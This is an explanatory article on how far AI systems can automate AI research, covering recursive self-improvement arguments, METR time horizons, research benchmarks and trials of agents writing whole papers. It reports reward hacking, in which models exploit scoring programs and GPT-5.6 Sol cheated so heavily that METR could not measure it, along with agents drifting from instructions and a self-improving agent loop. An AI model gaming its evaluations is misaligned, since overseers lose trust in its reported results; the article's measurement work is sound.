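# How far AI systems could automate AI research and development, and what capability transfer across domains implies

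## What it means to automate AI research

Automating AI research and development (R&D) means handing some or all of the work of developing AI over to AI systems. Leading AI companies already do this with agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, agents at these companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

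People in the field disagree about how much this matters. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. They write that some observers see the early stages of a loop in which AI improves itself, while others see something closer to the change from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to digital spreadsheets.

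### How developers make a frontier model

Most frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) are large language models. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes these as models trained on large bodies of text, typically by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This stage, called pretraining, begins with staff collecting and cleaning the data, which is laborious because poor data lead to poor predictions. A program then makes very many small adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Understanding AI*, an online introduction, lists two openly available models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

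A pretrained model only continues text. To make it follow instructions, developers train it further on examples of tasks with correct responses. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program or another model scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL suits verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, such as code with tests. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits RL on such tasks with a number of recent gains, particularly in coding and mathematics. Someone has to build environments for these tasks, which are simulated settings with a goal and a scoring rule. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments.

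Throughout development, teams evaluate the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Infrastructure engineers keep large clusters of chips running, recover failed training runs and keep the finished model available to users.

All of this takes computing power, or compute. Experiment compute is the part researchers use to test ideas rather than to train the final model. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and researchers express this gain as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the old algorithms would need to get the same result. If a new method needs one unit of compute to do what used to take three, its multiplier is three. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, so a developer with ten times the training compute and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty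 times the effective compute.

### Six phases of the work

Economists who track automation usually start from O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations down into tasks. It is too coarse for AI research. Under the closest occupation, the first task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could be almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. With examples from Epoch AI, a research group, and from the task lists of Toner and colleagues, the categories are:

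- Decide: choose among research ideas and divide up the compute, or settle whether to scale up a new training recipe.
- Design: turn a hypothesis into an experiment, or draw up a benchmark.
- Build: write the code for the experiment, collect a dataset, build a simulated environment.
- Run: watch a training run in progress, catch problems as they emerge and restore the run to a healthy course.
- Analyse: work out why an experiment gave an unexpected result.
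- Communicate: write a memo that gives colleagues the main findings.

Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of training instead, but writing code for experiments would then have appeared under every stage. It split tasks further where AI would plausibly take over their parts at very different times. It rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything; at 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request and a person supervises; at 5, people have little or no involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are its own judgement, though OpenAI has since used the taxonomy on its own data. The taxonomy also reflects how people do research now, and AI systems might share findings without memos or make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

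Researchers have long expected some categories of AI research work to be automated before others. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), participants considered engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and predicted that near-term automation would centre on coding.

### Tasks, researchers and progress

An AI system can do a research task without making any researcher faster, and it can make researchers much faster without speeding up AI progress by the same amount. Many disputes about automation come from confusing the ability to do research tasks, the speed of researchers, and the rate of AI progress.

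The best-known measure of progress on tasks is the time horizon, used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time (or another stated share), where length means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the system takes. The measure depends on which tasks are included, and Epoch AI doubts that benchmark tasks such as fine-tuning a small model resemble coordinating five projects without a clear criterion of success. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, find good evidence that AI can do many separate research tasks, but name whole research projects as an obvious gap.

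Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half choosing experiments and studying results. An agent that wrote all the code instantly would at most double the researcher's speed, and the gain would be smaller if the code needed careful checking. AI can therefore succeed at a large share of tasks but provide only a modest uplift, because the remaining tasks still take as long as before.

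Acceleration of progress is how many times faster model capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains why it should be smaller than labour uplift. Progress depends on compute, data and research work, and AI assistance directly speeds up only the research work. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, and every further experiment draws on the same limited supply of chips. Linch concludes that if the pace of overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up research work by far more than that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly cautions that although the company's researchers write more code and run more experiments, overall progress probably won't speed up as much.

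The numbers can differ widely, as the case of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows. The company stated in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of its merged code. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Neither number can be derived from the other. The baselines also differ, because labour uplift compares work with AI to work without it, whereas researchers already had some help from AI during METR's earlier period.

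### The feedback loop

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, published the classic version of the idea that machines might improve machines in 1965, before any of these measures existed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, who quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), objected that such a machine would not be humankind's tool.

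Good's argument does not show that better machines would lead to an explosion. Each machine might improve on its predecessor by a smaller margin, and progress could level off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, framed the issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a question of returns, or how much new cognitive ability comes from reinvesting existing ability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two opposing forces. AI researchers speed up progress by building more capable AI researchers, while diminishing returns to research slow it down. Economists have since modelled how these forces interact.

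Current versions of the argument start from a less capable machine than Good's, one that can do AI research but need not surpass people at everything. They rely instead on there being many such machines. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation GovAI points out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI R&D, while developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, which could add the equivalent of millions more. GovAI uses "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

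Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in a weak and a strong sense. The weak sense is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better, and people may take part at every step. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) uses this sense when it says the process "may already be underway" with humans still in the loop. Linch also places the world in the early-to-middle stages of this process. The AI Security Institute reserves the term for the strong sense, full automation with no human intervention, and by that standard it has not begun. Two writers can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is happening while agreeing on the facts. Salvaggio challenges the strong sense in particular, arguing that a loop needs some signal to distinguish improvements from mere changes, and that many copies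 of one model, without new information, may converge on the same few ideas.

### Milestones

In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposes measuring how close AI R&D is to automation in the strong sense by imagining how much progress would slow without people. By this test, AI R&D is fully automated when the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks would fall by less than 25%. Cotra calls this threshold arbitrary and defines three other points on the same scale.

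The lowest level is adequacy, where AI systems can make some progress on their own, however slowly. No major sector of the economy has ever reached it. If modern farm machines vanished, a farm's yield would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people it would fall by 100%. These two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and machines complement each other. So even a huge contribution from AI doesn't prove that AI could do the work alone. At parity, removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner is now only a hindrance.

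In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI systems had probably not reached adequacy in AI research, and that agents left to themselves would get stuck and progress would halt within weeks. This estimate is hard to check because no company would hand its research over to AI systems as soon as they became barely adequate, so the milestone could pass without anyone noticing.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by skill. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. An automated coder can replace a project's whole coding staff, meaning that a project using 5% of its compute for automated coders, with no human coders, would go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a simpler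 definition, that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date for this was then mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. Both definitions roughly apply Cotra's parity to coding alone.

A superhuman AI researcher is an automated coder that also matches the top human researcher in research taste, and so makes all human researchers obsolete. The AI Futures Project treats this as a separate step because once a project runs short of experiment compute, faster coding helps less and less, and progress depends more on how much the project learns from each experiment. The definition is in one respect stricter than Cotra's test, because a company whose AI systems had only ordinary taste might still lose its staff and slow down by less than 25% if those systems were fast and numerous enough.

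Company milestones can be much looser. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This milestone concerns the tasks the system can do and doesn't establish what would happen to the research without people.

### The question of transfer

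Good defined his machine as better than people at everything, so he did not have to ask whether a machine that could design machines would be good at anything else. The current argument starts from skill at AI research, so it needs separate grounds for expecting ability at other tasks. The AI Futures Project has a milestone for general ability, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but describes its own conversion from AI research ability to general ability as very rough.

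Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, predicted in November 2026 that AI systems would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months. He expected those systems to lead, by 2030 or earlier, to systems that match the best experts in every field. Salvaggio replies that the recent gains are in tasks whose results can be verified, especially coding, and that progress on these tasks doesn't mean there will be progress in the other abilities self-improvement would require.

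The dispute is over capability transfer, which is improvement in one domain that results from training or progress in another. It could happen in two ways. Training on code and experiments might directly make a model better at, say, legal work, because both require the same kinds of reasoning. Or the model might remain poor at legal work but be able to build a successor that is good at it. To do that, it would need data on legal work and a way to score attempts at it, and no program can yet check a legal brief as reliably as tests check code.

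## Benchmark scores on research and engineering tasks

Code can be checked automatically, which makes it suitable for RL and easy to test AI systems on. Much of the evidence about AI's ability to do research therefore comes from benchmarks of verifiable tasks.

A research benchmark needs a task, an environment where an agent attempts it, and a scoring rule. Many also have a human baseline, a record of how well or how quickly people do the same task. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, has all four. Its tasks are 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The agent gets each competition's data and instructions, and a program compares the agent's predictions with answers the agent hasn't seen. The human baseline is the competition's leaderboard, and the main score is the share of competitions in which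 the agent would have won at least a bronze medal.

A score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and the result of each step. When METR (2026) moved its tests from one software framework to another, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old framework, apparently because its scaffold suited them slightly better.

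### How METR calculates a time horizon

A benchmark score of 60% does not correspond to any particular amount of useful work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed the time horizon to express what AI systems can do in terms of what people can do. Most of the paper's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

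METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI agents and generally the same tools, and asks them to work as fast as they can (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). According to the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success in the original study, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

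METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If three people finish a task in two, four and eight hours and a fourth gives up, METR ignores the failed attempt and counts the task as four hours long, the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

Next, METR runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly certain success on very short tasks to nearly certain failure on very long ones. One way to write it is:

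p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

Here t is the length of the task and p is the agent's chance of success, so the left side is the odds of success. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and b that best match the results. The value of h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

If an agent has an h of four hours and a b of 1, its odds of success are one to one (50%) on four-hour tasks, four to one (80%) on one-hour tasks, and one to four (20%) on 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is therefore four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. If b were 0.5 instead, success would decline more gradually with task length, and the agent would reach 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less.

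Real models can look more like the second case. In February 2026, METR first estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours for 50% success but only about one hour for 80% success. The headline number is nearly always the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon is the relevant one for someone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five.

Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

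### Growth since 2019

The table lists METR's estimates for some leading models since 2019. The estimate in the last row is based on a new set of tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
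| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | 16 hours or more | beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | – |

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated shorter doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

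The individual estimates became much less certain as the models improved. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take even the corrected number literally, because the benchmark is nearly saturated. The best systems solve almost every task in a saturated benchmark, so it can no longer show which of them is better. To locate the 50% point, METR needs many tasks that a model usually fails, and it was running out of them.

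In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper bound on Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others. Only five tasks in the set take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

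In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks, which includes open-ended tasks and much longer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by the news site The Information that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for this length at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours, or about a work week.

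### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error affects all models alike, so it would move the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

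ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and might change the slope. The choice of tasks also affects the slope. The larger set that METR introduced in January shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimates for GPT-4 fell and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

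Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed most of this flat region between GPT-4 in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, which had a horizon of about 40 minutes, so the trend probably exaggerates progress in that period. The growth since then is much less affected, because Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily above 30 minutes.

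Even allowing generously for error, the models of 2026 can do much longer software tasks than those of 2024. In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark points out that many AI research tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person a few hours. He concludes that models can now do this kind of work. This holds most clearly for tasks with explicit instructions and a definite result.

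### Which phases of research the benchmarks cover

Other benchmarks test narrower skills that AI developers use. The table gives results that Clark collected and shows which phases of research, in Epoch AI's classification, each benchmark mainly covers.

| Benchmark | Main phases | Human comparison | First score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Build | None | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
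| MLE-bench | Build, run | Kaggle leaderboards | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Run | None | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| Anthropic's training-speed test | Build, run | 4× in 4 to 8 hours | 2.9× (May 2025) | 52× (April 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Build, run, analyse | 51% | – | 25–28% (April 2026) |

Benchmarks cover building far better than other parts of AI R&D. In SWE-bench, agents fix real problems that users have reported in open-source software. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, agents recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. Much of AI engineering is less like this, because developers rarely have a finished program to compare the new one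 with.

OpenAI's PaperBench, released in April 2025, comes closer to research. Agents have to reproduce the main results of 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code themselves. No simple test can score work this large, so OpenAI and the papers' authors wrote a marking scheme for each paper, with 8,316 items in total, and a language model does the marking. The best agent at the time scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, people with or studying for a machine-learning PhD reached 41% after 48 hours of work. PaperBench is a good test of building and running experiments, but the papers supply the ideas and much of the experimental design.

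CORE-Bench is easier because the agent gets the paper's code. It has to install the right software, run the code and find the answers to questions in the output. Researchers often do this tedious work, and current agents can evidently do it too. One of CORE-Bench's creators declared the benchmark solved in December 2025.

In Anthropic's test, a model has to speed up a program as much as possible. The program trains a small language model on an ordinary processor instead of the specialised chips that developers normally use. The score is the average speed-up over the original program, and Clark reports that a human researcher would be expected to need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The results do not establish how long a person would need to make it 52 times faster, or whether a person could. They also can't be read as a compute multiplier for frontier training, because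 a program that can run 52 times faster had a lot of waste, and the code that companies use for their largest training runs presumably has much less.

Writing kernels is a more direct test of efficiency at the frontier. Kernels are pieces of code that carry out basic operations, such as multiplying matrices, on a particular chip, and they affect how much useful work a developer gets from its hardware. Several research groups have used AI to write them, including one at Meta that uses the results in its own infrastructure. Clark notes that no kernel benchmark has become popular enough to show progress over time.

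PostTrainBench is the most demanding test in the table. An agent gets a small pretrained model and must train it to score as high as possible on a particular benchmark, in an area such as competition mathematics, health questions or coding. The result is compared with the version of the same model that its developer trained and released, which is a high standard because experienced teams made those versions. As of April 2026, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about half as much as the human teams. Clark describes this as about half the improvement that people achieved, although the exact share depends on how well the models scored before further training.

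METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, is unusual in comparing people and agents over different lengths of time. It has seven research engineering problems, on which METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by human experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents made quick progress and then gained little from extra time, while the experts kept improving. This matters because important research problems take longer than a few hours. However, the models tested are now two years old, and METR has since included the RE-Bench problems in its time horizon tasks, on which newer models do far better.

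These benchmarks test only small-scale experiments. The models in PostTrainBench have at most about 4 billion parameters, and none of the benchmarks involves managing a training run that lasts for weeks on thousands of chips. A run of that size is too expensive to repeat for every new model, so benchmarks are unlikely to cover it soon.

The benchmarks test analysis mostly indirectly. In PostTrainBench, an agent that trains a model badly could improve it by working out what went wrong or by trying many settings until one worked. Both approaches could earn the same score, because the score depends only on the final model. CORE-Bench has questions about experimental output, but they require the agent to find a result, which is much easier than explaining a surprising one.

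There is far less evidence on design and decisions, and what exists is less favourable to the models. In one of METR's newer tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Earlier in 2026, METR had found agents significantly weaker on problems that required strategic judgement than on those where they could easily check their progress.

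None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can choose a promising research direction or divide compute among competing projects. It may take months to learn whether such a choice was right, and nobody can go back to see how the alternative would have turned out. An agent can also get full marks on most of these benchmarks without showing that it can explain its work clearly to colleagues.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

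Benchmark tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, even in the phases they cover well, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. An engineer at an AI company also knows the code, remembers why the team abandoned an earlier approach and can ask a colleague what an instruction means. The people METR times have none of this background. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced member of the team might need much less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of an experienced engineer's work.

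Automatic scoring adds to the gap. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it may not detect that the code is hard to read or breaks the project's conventions. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, mainly for reasons like these. A rejected change may need only a little more work, but a person or another agent still has to do it. METR similarly found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than with an automatic test.

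Models can also get points by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR looks for such runs using language models, keyword searches and human reviewers. In June 2026 it found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not produce a reliable time horizon. Metavert reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The lowest estimate may be too low, since the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. The highest counts tasks as successes even though the model didn't do them.

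Another risk is contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers during training. SWE-bench uses public software projects, and people often publish their solutions to Kaggle competitions, so a model might recall a solution it could not have worked out. METR keeps some tasks private and will only use them with model providers that retain no data from the tests. Contamination is less of a worry in PostTrainBench and Anthropic's speed test, where an agent must produce something that measurably works and there is no single answer to remember.

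Tests on real work give some idea of the combined effect of these problems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest overall benchmark results, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. This is one small organisation's standard, and a model that falls short of it can still save an employee a lot of time.

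*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from an index of general capability instead of measuring them on METR's tasks. The finding that benchmark horizons are longer is better supported, because OpenAI itself has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

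METR has responded by adding tasks that people must judge, but these take longer to score and the judges may disagree. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the November update, expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

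## Trials in which AI systems run whole research projects

A benchmark supplies the problem and the measure of success. In a whole research project, a system also has to choose an idea, decide what evidence would test it and recognise when that evidence is too weak. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what AI does in practice. Several groups have therefore given AI systems a broad topic or an open question and judged the resulting papers.

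### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed the AI Scientist with university researchers to carry out machine-learning projects from idea to paper. It is a scaffold that runs existing language models through four phases, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*:

1. Idea: A model proposes ideas within a field that people have chosen, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
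2. Experiment: The system writes a program for an experiment, runs it and plots the results. It then branches out, repairing programs that crashed and trying to improve on those that worked, while a model selects the most promising branches. The search goes from a basic prototype through tuning and the main experiments to ablations, which remove parts of a method to find out which ones matter.
3. Write-up: A model fills in a conference template section by section from the system's notes and plots, and looks up papers to cite.
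4. Review: A model writes five reviews of the paper, and a further step combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

A paper takes between several hours and more than 15 hours.

The team submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. People gave the system the workshop's theme, picked the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the three papers, but did not edit them. The workshop reviewed 43 papers, and its reviewers knew that some came from an AI system but not which ones. Two of the three papers fell short of the average threshold for acceptance, while the third scored 6, 7 and 6, which was above it. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the third paper, but the team had arranged in advance to withdraw all three.

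The workshop's bar was fairly low. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged none of its three papers good enough for the main conference. Yamada and colleagues argue that picking outputs by hand only saved money, since the system would have written the same three papers anyway, along with others. They are right that it would have written those papers, but the picking also affected the success rate. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, the team submitted the three papers it thought were best, so a typical paper from the system would probably have had less than a one-in-three chance of acceptance.

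Yamada and colleagues also used the automated reviewer to compare models, and found that newer models produced papers with higher scores. They checked the reviewer against real ICLR decisions. On papers from 2025 its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as for human reviewers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. These shares were 83% and 48% for the automated reviewer, and 48% and 83% for people in an experiment at another conference. The automated reviewer therefore accepts about half of the papers that a conference rejects. Its scores may still rank models in the right order, but its acceptance of a paper is weak evidence that the paper is good.

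### Two open questions and $3,000 each

In July 2026, researchers from Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions reported a trial with newer models and stricter judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They decided against blind peer review because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. Acceptance also depends heavily on luck. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees assess the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

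In what they call a shadow evaluation, researchers give an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent cannot find the answer online or recall it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credits for computing, open web access and five days, later extended to six. It could start subagents (other instances of the model) and get feedback on its drafts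 from one of them and from outside AI reviewing tools. Besides extending the deadline, people fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable draft.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging their computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own early ideas, and the team found no significant attempt to make weak results look strong. Kirgis and colleagues identify five kinds of failure in what the agents did with those hypotheses.

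| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what a publishable result needs | Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets |
| Uncreative response to criticism | AI reviews found many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats |
| Little backtracking | One agent dropped six approaches to the detector within 14 hours and then argued that such a detector was impossible |
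| Poor use of resources | Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent |
| Instruction drift | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit |

The agents had plenty of time to do better. The agent working on personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Buntz (2026) reports in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* that the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their budgets.

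The team then repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days. It did find a real dataset, but its experiments were too small and it made no new contribution, so the failures do not seem limited to one model or scaffold.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that the core team is known for doubting that recursive self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. Still, bias alone cannot easily explain the low scores, because the experts criticised the choice of data and the reasoning. A bigger limitation is that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released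 stronger models, and that the team could not properly test even the strongest model of the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### Search against a fixed score

Agents have done much better on projects that amount to a search for a higher score. Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is among the simplest examples. An agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short training session and measures the result. It builds on the edits that improve the result and discards the rest. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, works with a population of programs. A language model proposes changes, an automatic test scores the new versions, and the search continues from the promising ones. Its developers reported improvements on mathematical and computing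 tasks.

In both systems, gains accumulate because each attempt starts from code that earlier attempts improved. But the code is separate from the system that improves it, so Autoresearch can produce a better training program without becoming better at finding the next improvement.

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, goes a step further by making a research agent the thing to improve. It changes only the agent's scaffold and leaves the underlying language model alone. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a cycle with four steps:

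1. An outer agent reads the code of the best research agent so far, along with earlier versions and their grades, and proposes a rewrite.
2. The rewritten agent attempts a fixed set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and the engineering of AI agents. It has a fixed budget for each task, sees a public score as it works and submits one solution.
3. A program scores each solution on data that the agent has not seen. With T tasks and private scores r₁ to r_T, the agent's grade is the average, g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T.
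4. If the grade beats the best so far, the rewritten agent becomes the starting point for the next cycle. Otherwise the old one stays.

Hiding the private scores makes it harder for an agent to get a high grade by exploiting the test. Because the budget is fixed, an agent has to use the money better to get a higher grade.

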